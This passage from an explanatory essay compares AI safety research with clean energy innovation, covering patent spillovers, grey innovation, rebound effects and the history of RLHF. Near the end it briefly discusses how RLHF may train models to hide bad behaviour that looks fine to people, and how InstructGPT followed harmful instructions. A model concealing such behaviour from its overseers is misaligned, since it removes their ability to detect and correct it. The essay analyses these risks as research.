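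The switch away from dirty goods has no close parallel in AI either. Buyers can replace coal power with solar power, but they can't replace capability with safety, because they want both in the same system. So the two look more like complements, with an elasticity below 1. The right-hand side of Donald's condition then becomes negative, so lock-in is impossible however little knowledge the fields share. This would be reassuring if buyers paid for safety whenever it was scarce. They may well pay for an assistant that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay to protect everyone else.

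The most serious difference is that Donald's results concern the ratio of the two technologies. In his steady state, both stocks of knowledge grow at the same rate, so at 2 percent a year dirty knowledge doubles every 35 years, even after a successful reform. If AI risk depends on how capable systems are, as well as on how far safety lags behind, a better ratio may not reduce the risk.

The ratio also doesn't show which way knowledge flows. Suppose funding has put safety knowledge at 125 and capability knowledge at 100, and Φ is 0.8. If all the spillovers run from capability to safety, safety research is about 16 percent less productive than it would be if the stocks were equal, because it has less left to borrow, and capability research is unaffected. If they all run from safety to capability, capability research is about 20 percent more productive and safety research is unaffected. Relative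 productivity is the same in both cases, so for a given growth rate Donald's formulas give the same amplification and half-life.

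## How separate are clean and dirty knowledge in the patent record?

Patents are economists' main evidence on how much the development of one technology draws on knowledge from another. US patent applicants must by law list the earlier inventions they consulted, and an examiner checks the list and adds to it. Economists treat these citations as evidence that one invention drew on another. Su Jung Jee and Sugandha Srivastav's *Knowledge spillovers between clean and dirty technologies* (2024) uses them to test the claim, made in a footnote by Acemoglu and colleagues, that progress in fossil fuels does not lead directly to new renewable technology.

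### Measuring distance by citations

Jee and Srivastav studied about 6 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2020 and the 55 million citations between them. Using existing classification schemes and some tags of their own, they labelled 258,078 patents as clean (inventions that reduce greenhouse gas emissions) and 145,753 as dirty (inventions that increase them). They labelled more efficient versions of dirty technologies as grey.

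They then traced each clean patent's citations backwards and counted the steps on the shortest path to a dirty patent. A clean patent that cites a dirty patent is at distance 1. One patent for solar cells with high-transmission glass is at distance 2, because it cites a patent on infrared-absorbing glass, which cites a dirty patent on heating molten glass. A clean patent with no path to a dirty one is unconnected.

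Only 7.5 percent of clean patents cite a dirty patent directly. Another 65 percent are linked to one indirectly, and 27 percent have no link. The most common distance is three steps, and 53 percent of clean patents are within three steps of a dirty patent. About 20 percent are linked by a longer path. Jee and Srivastav conclude that moving from dirty to clean innovation will often be difficult, especially at distances of three or more.

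They also describe clean and dirty patents as relatively close, because two randomly chosen US patents are 8.5 steps apart on average. But the 8.5 is the distance to one particular patent, while the 3 is the distance to the nearest of 145,753 dirty patents, which would be shorter even if the fields were unrelated. The average clean patent cites nine earlier patents. If each of those cites nine more, and so on, three steps lead back to as many as 819 patents. About 2.4 percent of all patents are dirty, so 819 patents picked at random would include about 20 dirty ones. A three-step path is therefore weak evidence that a clean inventor learned anything from a dirty invention.

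Direct citations are better evidence, and they suggest that the fields are fairly separate. If citations were random, a patent with nine citations would cite at least one dirty patent about 20 percent of the time. Many patents cite far fewer than nine others, so the actual chance rate is somewhat lower, but the observed 7.5 percent is still low. On this evidence, the footnote is roughly right for the average clean technology.

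### Geothermal energy, carbon capture and solar cells

Technologies vary widely around this average. Geothermal energy, clean metals and carbon capture have the highest proportions of direct citations to dirty patents. Geothermal engineers survey rock, drill wells and lay pipelines, as oil companies do. Carbon capture equipment has to fit the coal plant or factory whose emissions it collects, so its designers need to know how that plant works.

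Solar cell patents have almost no direct links to dirty patents. A fossil fuel plant generates electricity by turning a turbine, while a solar cell converts light into electricity without one. Wind, hydroelectric and some marine power also use turbines, and their patents cite dirty technology more often than solar patents do. Nuclear power has the largest share of patents with no connection to dirty patents at all.

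Most technical AI safety research resembles carbon capture, so the energy average is a poor guide to AI. The carbon capture result suggests that safety research will draw heavily on capability research, but it doesn't show how much capability research will draw on safety research.

Jee and Srivastav also find that the distance from clean to dirty patents has grown over time, even though patents now cite more earlier work, which should shorten the citation paths between them. They attribute this to a growing share of clean patents for electric and hybrid vehicles, solar cells and energy-saving computing. A protective field can therefore become more separate if researchers move to the parts that depend least on the dirty field, even if its individual technologies don't change.

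### Bridging technologies

Many of the indirect links run through bridging technologies, which are neither clean nor dirty but draw on one and contribute to the other. They often involve control systems, data processing, or the management of heat and waste. The table gives four of Jee and Srivastav's examples.

| Dirty technology | Bridging technology | Clean technology |
|---|---|---|
| Starting combustion engines | Control of electric motors | Circuits for wind and solar power |
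| Drilling for oil and gas | Heat pumps and heat exchange | Geothermal energy |
| Controlling fuel injection and ignition | Program control and computer memory | Energy-efficient computing |
| Particle traps for diesel exhaust | Filtration | Reducing indoor air pollution |

Jee and Srivastav regard these bridges as an opportunity. An oil company that can't move straight into geothermal energy might first develop its skills in heat exchange, and a government could subsidise that step. For an AI safety funder, though, bridges make side effects harder to trace. Suppose a safety team develops a better way to collect human judgements, a data company adopts it, and capability researchers buy the company's data. Those researchers may never cite the safety paper, although their work depends on it.

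### What the patent figures leave out

The most important limit on Jee and Srivastav's figures for AI is that their main analysis leaves out the 31,053 patents tagged as both clean and dirty. Most of these concern ways of reducing pollution from carbon-intensive processes. Leaving them out suits a study of a radical switch to clean technology, but it makes the two fields look more separate, because these patents belong to both. If each one counted as a direct link, the share of clean patents with a direct link would rise from 7.5 percent to between 17 and 19 percent, depending on whether the published total of clean patents already includes them.

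The main results also cover only what clean inventors took from dirty technology. The reverse flow appears only in a supplementary figure, but its AI equivalent, from safety to capability, is the worrying one. A small flow in one direction doesn't imply a small flow in the other. Offshore wind developers learned a lot from offshore oil about building on the seabed, but that doesn't mean oil companies learned as much from wind.

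Citations are an imperfect measure of learning in either direction. In Jee and Srivastav's data, inventors supplied 62 percent of the citations and examiners added the rest, sometimes for inventions the inventor may never have heard of. Jee and Srivastav defend the measure with a survey in which inventors had usually communicated directly with the inventors they cited. *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, a report on a survey of patent holders, gives the measure weaker support. Inventors reported more communication with inventors they had cited than with a comparison group, so citations do contain information about learning. But inventors could recall no communication behind about half of all citations, and some citations linked inventions with no obvious technological relationship.

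Some of this noise is systematic. *Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research* lists four sources of distortion: the patent office, the period and technology, the examiner, and strategic behaviour by applicants. The official list of citations on a patent's front page is especially unreliable where inventors draw on academic science. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) compares the academic articles on that list with those mentioned in the patent's text. Only 24 percent of the front-page articles appeared in the text, and 31 percent of the articles in the text appeared on the front page. The citations in the text seemed to track flows of knowledge more accurately.

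Much knowledge also moves without leaving a citation. Jee and Srivastav acknowledge that patents miss trade secrets and tacit knowledge, the skills people have but can't easily write down. An engineer who leaves an oil company for a wind company takes those skills along, and so does a researcher who learns to train large models on a safety team and then joins a capability team.

Citations also can't show when the dirty industry benefits from using clean technology as a product. The Norwegian oil company Equinor developed an 88-megawatt offshore wind farm to supply electricity to five oil and gas platforms. The wind farm could help the platforms produce oil even if no oil engineer learned anything from a wind patent. A citation study of AI would likewise miss the product, investment and permission routes, because it can detect only reuse.

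Even a perfect record of who learned from whom wouldn't show how much the learning mattered. A clean patent at distance 1 might depend entirely on the dirty invention it cites or only mention it in passing. Donald's spillover estimates have the same weakness because they rely on citation shares.

### Spillovers to the rest of the economy

Other research measures how much clean inventions help later inventors in any field. *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, by Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (first published in 2013), compared clean and dirty patents in energy production, cars, fuel and lighting. Clean patents received on average 43 percent more citations than dirty ones, and the patents citing them were more prominent. The advantage held in all four fields, and the spillovers from clean patents were comparable to those from information technology.

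Later versions changed the method but reached similar conclusions. In 2014, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used the whole history of citations to count indirect spillovers as well. In 2017 they adapted PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links, and found that spillovers from clean technologies were up to 40 percent higher than those from dirty ones. They also found that clean spillovers added more to the market value of firms.

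These differences matter for subsidies. Companies tend to invest in each field until the last pound earns about the same in all of them, so moving a pound from dirty to clean research barely changes private profits. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues argue that the move has a meaningful economic effect only if one field benefits outsiders more than the other. Clean research appears to do so, and they therefore see a case for subsidising it even before counting the reduction in pollution.

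Large spillovers from AI safety research would be a drawback if the outsiders who benefit are capability researchers. We can't tell from the 43 percent figure how large the equivalent drawback is in energy, because it counts citations from every field without separating out those from dirty patents.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute the clean advantage to clean inventions having more general applications and being radically new, while dirty inventions tend to be incremental. If the same holds in AI, a general method for shaping a model's behaviour will spread further than a test for one specific hazard, and capability researchers will be among those who adopt it. Safety research is also young compared with most of computer science, so its early results may spread unusually widely.

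Clean technology's advantage depends on whether returns are counted nationally or globally. Martin and Verhoeven (2022) estimated what an extra research subsidy would have returned in different fields in the United Kingdom. Clean technologies ranked first for returns within the country, and tidal power and offshore wind did particularly well. Electrical engineering and emerging technologies such as wireless had slightly higher global returns than clean technologies. In every field, global returns were more than ten times those within the UK. A government that funds safety research should likewise expect most of the spillovers, wanted or unwanted, to go abroad.

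### Citations between AI safety and AI capability papers

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often AI safety papers and AI capability papers cite each other. The closest study, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), examines how interpretability, research into how models work internally, has influenced natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. It covers every paper from two leading NLP conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers they cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. It uses a trained classifier to sort the papers into research areas.

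Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside that area. Papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cited it most often. It was also the second most central area in the network, after large language models. But other areas also drew citations from outside, and interpretability did not stand out in this respect.

To find out what the citations meant, Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from other areas that a citation database marked as strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of them proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work. They conclude that the most influential work in the field acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. In their survey of 138 people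 in NLP, most respondents thought that the previous five years' progress would have been possible without interpretability and analysis, but slower.

This is good evidence that ideas spread beyond interpretability and some evidence that other researchers build on them, but it doesn't measure spillovers from safety to capability. The study counts as interpretability any paper that aims to explain how language systems behave, whether or not its purpose is safety, and the rest of NLP includes work on reducing bias as well as on making models more powerful. The study also omits the main machine learning conferences and the blog posts where safety researchers publish much of their interpretability work. Only one survey respondent worked in industry without doing research.

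Other studies measure related links. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) traces papers on responsible AI into patents and code repositories, which are closer to practical use than citations in other papers. But a repository that cites such a paper might contain a safeguard, a more capable product or both. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures links between researchers. A safety researcher can reach 23.6 percent of other safety researchers and 16.9 percent of ethics researchers within five steps in the paper's network of authors. The same method could show how closely safety researchers are connected to capability researchers, including through contacts that leave no citation.

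*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, an online analysis from 2026, examined the flow of knowledge from capability to safety. It used a language model to judge how much 477 safety papers and posts depended on the most capable models of their time, and found that only 13 needed such a model to establish their main result. The analysis could not include unpublished work inside the leading AI companies. This gap would be more serious in a study of the flow from safety to capability, because a company that uses a published safety method to train a more capable model need not publish anything about it.

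## What do efficiency gains in energy show about work that is only partly clean?

Economists use the term "grey innovation" for improvements that make a dirty technology more efficient without replacing it, such as an engine that burns less petrol. Much AI safety research is similar, since it improves a system that remains dangerous in other ways. Grey innovation can disappoint because people may use the improved technology more, and because researchers may neglect the clean technology that could have replaced it.

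### How carmakers respond to fuel prices

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied 3,412 firms and individual inventors in the car industry. They sorted patents into three classes:

- Clean patents cover electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. One is for a power supply that Yamaha designed for an electric vehicle.
- Grey patents cover the fuel efficiency of combustion engines. Electronic fuel injection, for example, monitors the engine and reduces wasted fuel.
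- Purely dirty patents cover everything else about combustion engines, such as a 12-cylinder design that gives more power and burns more fuel.

To screen out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. This left 6,419 clean patents and 18,652 combustion engine patents, including the grey ones.

Fuel taxes differ between countries, and carmakers sell in different markets, so a tax rise in one country affects some firms more than others. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, weighting each country's price by the share of the firm's pre-1986 patents filed there and adjusting for the size of each economy. If a firm had filed two thirds of those patents in the United States and one third in Germany, American prices counted for about two thirds of its fuel price before the size adjustment. They then examined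 how each firm's patenting from 1986 to 2005 changed with its fuel price.

In theory, higher fuel prices should encourage clean innovation and discourage purely dirty innovation, but they could either encourage or discourage grey innovation. They shrink the market for combustion cars but make each litre saved more valuable to the people who still buy them. The table shows the estimated elasticities, meaning the percentage change in patents associated with a 1 percent rise in the fuel price.

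| Patents counted | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.85 |
| Clean and grey together | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Grey only | 0.28 |
| Purely dirty and grey together | −0.57 |
| Purely dirty only | −0.83 |

The estimated effect of a fuel tax on grey patents is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so how well the tax appears to work depends on how economists classify those patents. The tax seems to encourage clean innovation only about half to two thirds as strongly when grey patents are counted as clean rather than separately, and it seems to discourage dirty innovation less when they are counted as dirty.

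Hybrid cars are a borderline case because they have both an electric motor and a combustion engine. When Aghion and colleagues reclassified them from clean to grey, the clean elasticity fell to 0.57 and was no longer statistically significant. The grey elasticity fell by more, so the gap between clean and grey widened slightly.

Classification matters even more for research subsidies. Public spending on research into energy-efficient transport had no detectable effect on clean patents, or on dirty patents when grey patents were counted among them. When grey patents were counted separately, 10 percent more public spending was associated with about 0.8 percent more grey patents. Most of the money was for energy efficiency, so an effect should appear there. An AI funder who sorts every project into "safety" or "capability" could miss the effect of a grant in the same way.

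In the same study, firms with a larger stock of their own grey patents later filed fewer purely dirty patents and, on weaker evidence, more clean ones. But firms filed more purely dirty patents if their inventors worked in countries where other firms had accumulated grey patents. Grey work might therefore move a firm away from dirty technology while helping its competitors improve theirs. The individual estimates are imprecise because the knowledge stocks are highly correlated with one another. Still, an AI company's safety work could plausibly have the same mixed effect.

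The main finding about fuel prices is better supported. Higher electricity prices discourage clean patents, the opposite of the effect of fuel prices, so general concern about the climate is unlikely to explain the results. However, under one alternative statistical method, the effect of fuel prices on clean patents is small and insignificant.

Patent counts also don't measure how much pollution each invention prevents. Aghion and colleagues project that fuel prices would have had to rise 40 percent from their 2005 level for clean knowledge to overtake dirty knowledge by 2020. They count grey patents as dirty in that projection. They concede that grey innovation might be enough to cut transport emissions, although they think this unlikely.

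### What cheap gas did to clean research

Natural gas is a partly clean fuel. A gas power station emits about 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1 kilogram for coal. Between 2007 and 2018, new drilling methods increased American shale gas production more than twelvefold, and gas overtook coal as the main fuel for electricity. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) examines the consequences of this shale gas boom.

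They calculated what happens when gas extraction becomes twice as productive. At first, emissions fall by about 4.5 percent. Power companies switch from coal to gas, which lowers emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5 percent, but energy also becomes cheaper, so people use 8 percent more electricity.

The effect on research takes longer. Scientists in the model can improve either fossil fuel power stations or green ones. Cheap gas makes improving the fossil fuel ones more profitable, so some scientists leave green research. Green energy then falls further behind, and lock-in widens the gap as it does in the 2012 model. By about 2023, emissions are higher than they would have been without the gas boom, and by 2100 they are 30 to 35 percent higher.

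American patents show the decline in green research that the model predicts. Renewable energy fell from 1.9 percent of US patent applications in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. The share of this decline due to gas is harder to determine. Across 32 countries, a 1 percent fall in the gas price was associated with a fall of about 0.25 percent in the ratio of green to fossil fuel patents. At that rate, halving the gas price would lower the ratio by 16 percent, about half of the 31 percent fall in the American ratio between 2006–10 and 2011–15. The estimate leaves out inventors' response to worldwide changes in gas prices, so the true effect could be larger.

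The decline may have other causes. Acemoglu and colleagues consider competition from Chinese solar panels, but point out that American wind patents declined too. They also acknowledge that inventors may have used up the easiest ideas. Jee and Srivastav, in *Knowledge spillovers between clean and dirty technologies*, link the decline partly to the end of a bubble in clean technology investment and to problems with venture capital funding.

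Whether the setback is permanent depends on policy. Under the policies of 2006 to 2020, the model economy never switches to green energy, although it would have without the boom. If the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act last forever, it switches, but much later than it would have without the boom. The boom costs the equivalent of 1.5 percent of yearly consumption in the first case and about 0.4 percent in the second.

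The permanent trap also depends on separability, which this model assumes, as the 2012 model did. Donald uses almost the same elasticity of substitution for electricity, but his estimated spillovers prevent lock-in. If he is right, cheap gas could still delay green energy for decades but would be less likely to prevent the switch altogether.

The boom would have been beneficial with the right policies. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best subsidy for green research is about 70 percent without the boom and roughly 25 percentage points higher in the boom's early decades, while the best carbon tax hardly changes. The partly clean fuel is therefore useful as long as the government also offsets its effect on research.

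A similar displacement could happen in AI. Suppose a company develops a filter that blocks most of its current models' harmful outputs. The filter reduces harm immediately, but if it satisfies customers and investors, fewer researchers may work on models that would be safe without one. A funder who looked only at the first few years would count the filter as a clear success, just as an observer of American electricity might have counted shale gas as one.

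### The rebound effect

Even if grey innovation has no effect on research, it may save less than engineers expect. The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because people use the improved technology more:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a new engine uses 20 percent less fuel per kilometre. If people drove the same distance, they would use 20 percent less fuel. But each kilometre now costs 20 percent less in fuel, so they drive more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of driving, which is the percentage change in distance for a 1 percent change in fuel cost per kilometre. With an elasticity of −0.3, for example, they would drive about 6 percent further.

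1. Distance rises by a factor of 0.8^(−0.3), or 1.069, so people drive about 7 percent further.
2. Fuel use is 0.8 × 1.069 = 0.855 of its old level, a saving of about 14.5 percent.
3. The rebound is 1 − (14.5 ÷ 20), or about 28 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

| Price elasticity of driving | Change in distance | Change in fuel use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −20% | 0% |
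| −0.3 | +7% | −14.5% | 28% |
| −1 | +25% | none | 100% |
| −1.2 | +31% | +4.6% | 123% |

At an elasticity of −1, the extra driving cancels the entire fuel saving. If driving responds more strongly than that, the more efficient engine increases total fuel use, an outcome known as Jevons' paradox.

The formula assumes that the saving makes the technology cheaper for the person who decides how much to use it. A filter that removes soot from a car's exhaust protects pedestrians but doesn't make driving cheaper, so it gives the driver no reason to drive more.

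Efficiency savings can also disappear without anyone driving further, and a rebound estimate based only on distance would miss this loss. Aghion and colleagues cite figures showing that the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5 percent between 1980 and 2004, while horsepower rose by 80 percent. Engines became much better at turning fuel into power, but manufacturers used most of the improvement to build larger and more powerful cars.

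The shale gas figures imply a larger rebound in electricity than in the driving example. If the expected saving is the 11.5 percent fall in emissions per unit and the actual saving is 4.5 percent, the rebound is about 61 percent. It ranges from 46 to 77 percent across the elasticities that Acemoglu and colleagues tried, and is higher when the rest of the economy can more easily use electricity in place of other inputs. This isn't a pure efficiency rebound, because the extra demand comes from cheaper gas and not from power stations that need less fuel.

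Researchers still dispute the size of the rebound across a whole sector or economy. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, simulations of the shale boom give conflicting results on whether it reduced emissions overall, while studies of actual power stations find significant short-run reductions. They also doubt that extra energy use mattered much in practice. They report that emissions from American electricity fell by 11.4 percent between 2006–10 and 2011–15, far more than the 4.5 percent in their model. But the model's figure is for emissions per unit, and other things besides gas changed in those years, so the comparison can't settle the size of the rebound.

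In Donald's model, even fully clean innovation causes a rebound because, as in the 2012 model, it makes the whole economy more productive. As a result, he finds that subsidising clean research without a carbon price reduces emissions only slowly.

### Harm per task in AI

The same arithmetic applies to harm from AI systems:

total harm = harm per task × number of tasks

Suppose an AI assistant does a million tasks a month and causes an average of $2 of harm per task, or $2 million a month. Safety researchers then halve the harm per task, and the number of tasks triples. Three million tasks at $1 each cause $3 million of harm, so total harm has risen by half.

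This doesn't show that the safety work was a mistake, because use might have grown without it. If the assistant would have done two million tasks anyway, harm without the safety work would have been $4 million, so the work prevented $1 million of harm. If use would have stayed at one million tasks, the work added $1 million of harm. At 1.5 million tasks, the work would have made no difference to total harm. Safety work that halves the harm per task reduces total harm unless it at least doubles the number of tasks.

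Growth in AI adoption therefore can't by itself show a rebound, because models have also become cheaper and more capable, and either change would increase their use. A company could get more useful evidence by giving a random half of its customers a more reliable version at the same price and comparing how much each half used it. Researchers could also use the method of the car study. Invented citations do more harm to a law firm than to a games studio, so if a new model invents fewer of them and use then grows faster at law firms than at games studios, better reliability is a likely cause.

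Studies like these would also have to record what people use AI for, because users may respond to a safer system by giving it riskier work, much as a carmaker may use a more efficient engine to build a more powerful car. Suppose an assistant at first only drafts emails, at $2 of harm per task, and researchers then halve the harm from every kind of task. Its owner now trusts it to make payments as well, which cause $20 of harm per task even after the improvement. If payments make up a tenth of its work, average harm rises to $2.90 per task, even though each kind of task does half as much harm as before.

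The size of the rebound also depends on who benefits from the safety work. Users will probably give more work to an assistant that has stopped deleting their files. Most users won't notice if researchers stop it from helping someone make a weapon, so that change should cause little direct rebound, although use could still grow through the permission route.

### Where the analogy with emissions fails

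Adding up harm works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne from one car does about as much damage as a tonne from another, and no single journey causes a climate disaster. But an AI catastrophe could come from a single failure, so the relevant measure is the chance that one ever happens, and average harm per task is a poor guide to that.

The arithmetic is similar if each task carries a small, independent risk of catastrophe. If the risk is one in a million per task and the system does 100,000 tasks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. Halving the risk per task and tripling the number of tasks raises that chance to about 13.9 percent, an increase of nearly half.

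But AI failures may not be independent, since many copies of a model can share the same fault. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden fault that would cause a catastrophe once the model is widely used. If the model is already widely used, a rebound that triples the number of tasks barely changes the risk, while safety work that halves the chance of the fault cuts the risk to 5 percent.

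Safety work could also reduce everyday harm without fixing the fault that could cause a catastrophe. An assistant that makes half as many ordinary mistakes may be just as likely to fail catastrophically. If people trust it more because it makes fewer mistakes, and let it run systems where such a failure would do far more damage, the risk of catastrophe would rise even though measured harm per task had fallen.

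## Did RLHF make AI systems safer, more capable, or both?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Alignment researchers developed it for goals that are hard to write down, and companies then used it to turn language models into products. To judge its effect on safety and capability, we need to know what the training changed in the models and how long companies would have gone without it if those researchers had not developed it.

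### How RLHF works

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. It can then continue a document, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

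1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For each of another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

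The reward model gives each response a single score. The gap between two scores corresponds to a prediction about people:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a contractor will prefer A. A two-point lead raises the chance to 88 percent. These predictions can't be very accurate, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The model predicted the preferred response 69.6 percent of the time for contractors whose rankings it had not trained on.

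A model that chases this score can drift into odd responses that the reward model overrates. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first step:

training score = reward − β × log(probability of the response now ÷ its probability after step 1)

With β at 0.02, a response that has become 1,000 times as likely loses about 0.14 points.

### From Atari games to InstructGPT

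Paul Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, tells its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. At OpenAI he considered testing it with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. Christiano and his co-authors published the method in 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games.

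An attempt to apply RLHF to language models that year looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano later took over the team. After a follow-up paper on summarising text, some team members began preparing RLHF for use in OpenAI's products, work that became InstructGPT.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, although both had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. For the largest model, the additional training on demonstrations and with reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, aligning existing models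 was a better investment than training larger ones. This is an argument for alignment research, but it would appeal equally to a product manager with no interest in safety.

InstructGPT was also safer than GPT-3 in some respects. On tasks where it had to stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic responses when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but this advantage disappeared without that request. RLHF had also made the model easier to direct, including for people who wanted to do harm with it. When the prompt asked for biased responses, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, against 0.29 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness during training, and they describe the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest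 limitation.

### The alignment tax

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is what developers sacrifice to make a system aligned. For InstructGPT, part of this tax was lower scores on standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this drop by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher is better. The prompts contained no worked examples, except on TruthfulQA, where they included six sample questions with answers.

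| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Much of the remaining loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. The mixed version then matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and scored 33.3 on DROP, compared with GPT-3's 35.3. The model had therefore kept most of the ability but used it less readily on questions in that format.

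Some alignment researchers argue that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that a technique makes a system more capable as well as more aligned. They welcome such techniques because competing companies would adopt them without being pressured to. Their usual example is RLHF, and the 85 percent preference rate supports their claim for the tasks OpenAI's customers set.

But "aligned" and "useful" overlap heavily in this case, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. A company that rewarded only helpfulness would probably keep most of the commercial gain, while training a model to refuse dangerous requests can still make it less useful. InstructGPT's negative alignment tax applies to following instructions, and is little evidence of how much usefulness a model loses by refusing them. A negative tax on one technique also doesn't mean that a safe system is easier to build than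 an unsafe one.

### New ability, easier access and commercial usefulness

People who say that RLHF made models "more capable" may have any of three effects in mind:

- **New ability.** The trained model can do something that the original couldn't do with any prompt or any practical number of attempts.
- **Easier access.** The original could do it, but only with a clever prompt or many attempts.
- **Commercial usefulness.** People will pay for the result, perhaps because it is polite and doesn't embarrass the company that sells it.

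Most of the improvement Ouyang and colleagues observed seems to come from making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in French, although its fine-tuning data contained few examples of either. GPT-3 could do both too, but needed more careful prompting. Two of the researchers each spent an hour searching for prompts that made GPT-3 follow instructions better. When GPT-3 used the best one, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time, down from 85. On the log-odds scale that the reward model uses, the prompt reduced InstructGPT's advantage by about half.

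Easier access to a model's capabilities can still increase risk. A model that needs expert prompting is of little use to most criminals or as an independent agent. But the danger then comes mainly from the original training, and withholding RLHF would only delay people discovering what the model can do.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and the systems still learn from that judge's expensive feedback.

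He gives several responses to the charge that RLHF sped up dangerous AI. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, so he expects the side effects of their work to be a small part of total progress. He "wildly" guesses that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thinks RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.

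He also argues that if researchers avoid making models useful, people will underestimate the models for longer, and investment will then arrive more suddenly. He would rather the large training runs happen earlier, since he expects most of the effective safety work to happen on systems close to the dangerous level. His argument assumes that people will rush ahead once they notice what the models can do. If governments or companies would use the extra time to prepare, the delay is worth more than he thinks.

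Another objection is that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to people, and some bad behaviour looks fine. Christiano replies that without RLHF companies would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still study the hidden problems by training models without RLHF. He doesn't claim that all work on RLHF is good for safety, and he thinks each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

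### ChatGPT and the critics

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months before Christiano's post. The main critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver, argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, growing faster than any earlier consumer application.

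Christiano thought other differences mattered more. ChatGPT was a free, simple chat service, whereas GPT-3 was mainly a tool for software developers. Few people had noticed how good language models already were, and he expected them to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

Oliver and Christiano ended up closer to agreement than they began. Oliver put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion in new investment would increase it by 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would arrive one to four weeks later. Oliver's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly toward general intelligence than most AI spending does.

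Both estimates are guesses about ChatGPT's total effect. Oliver attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks by his figures. The estimates also don't include his larger worry, that ChatGPT drew in more competitors and made regulation harder.

### Would companies have managed without this research?

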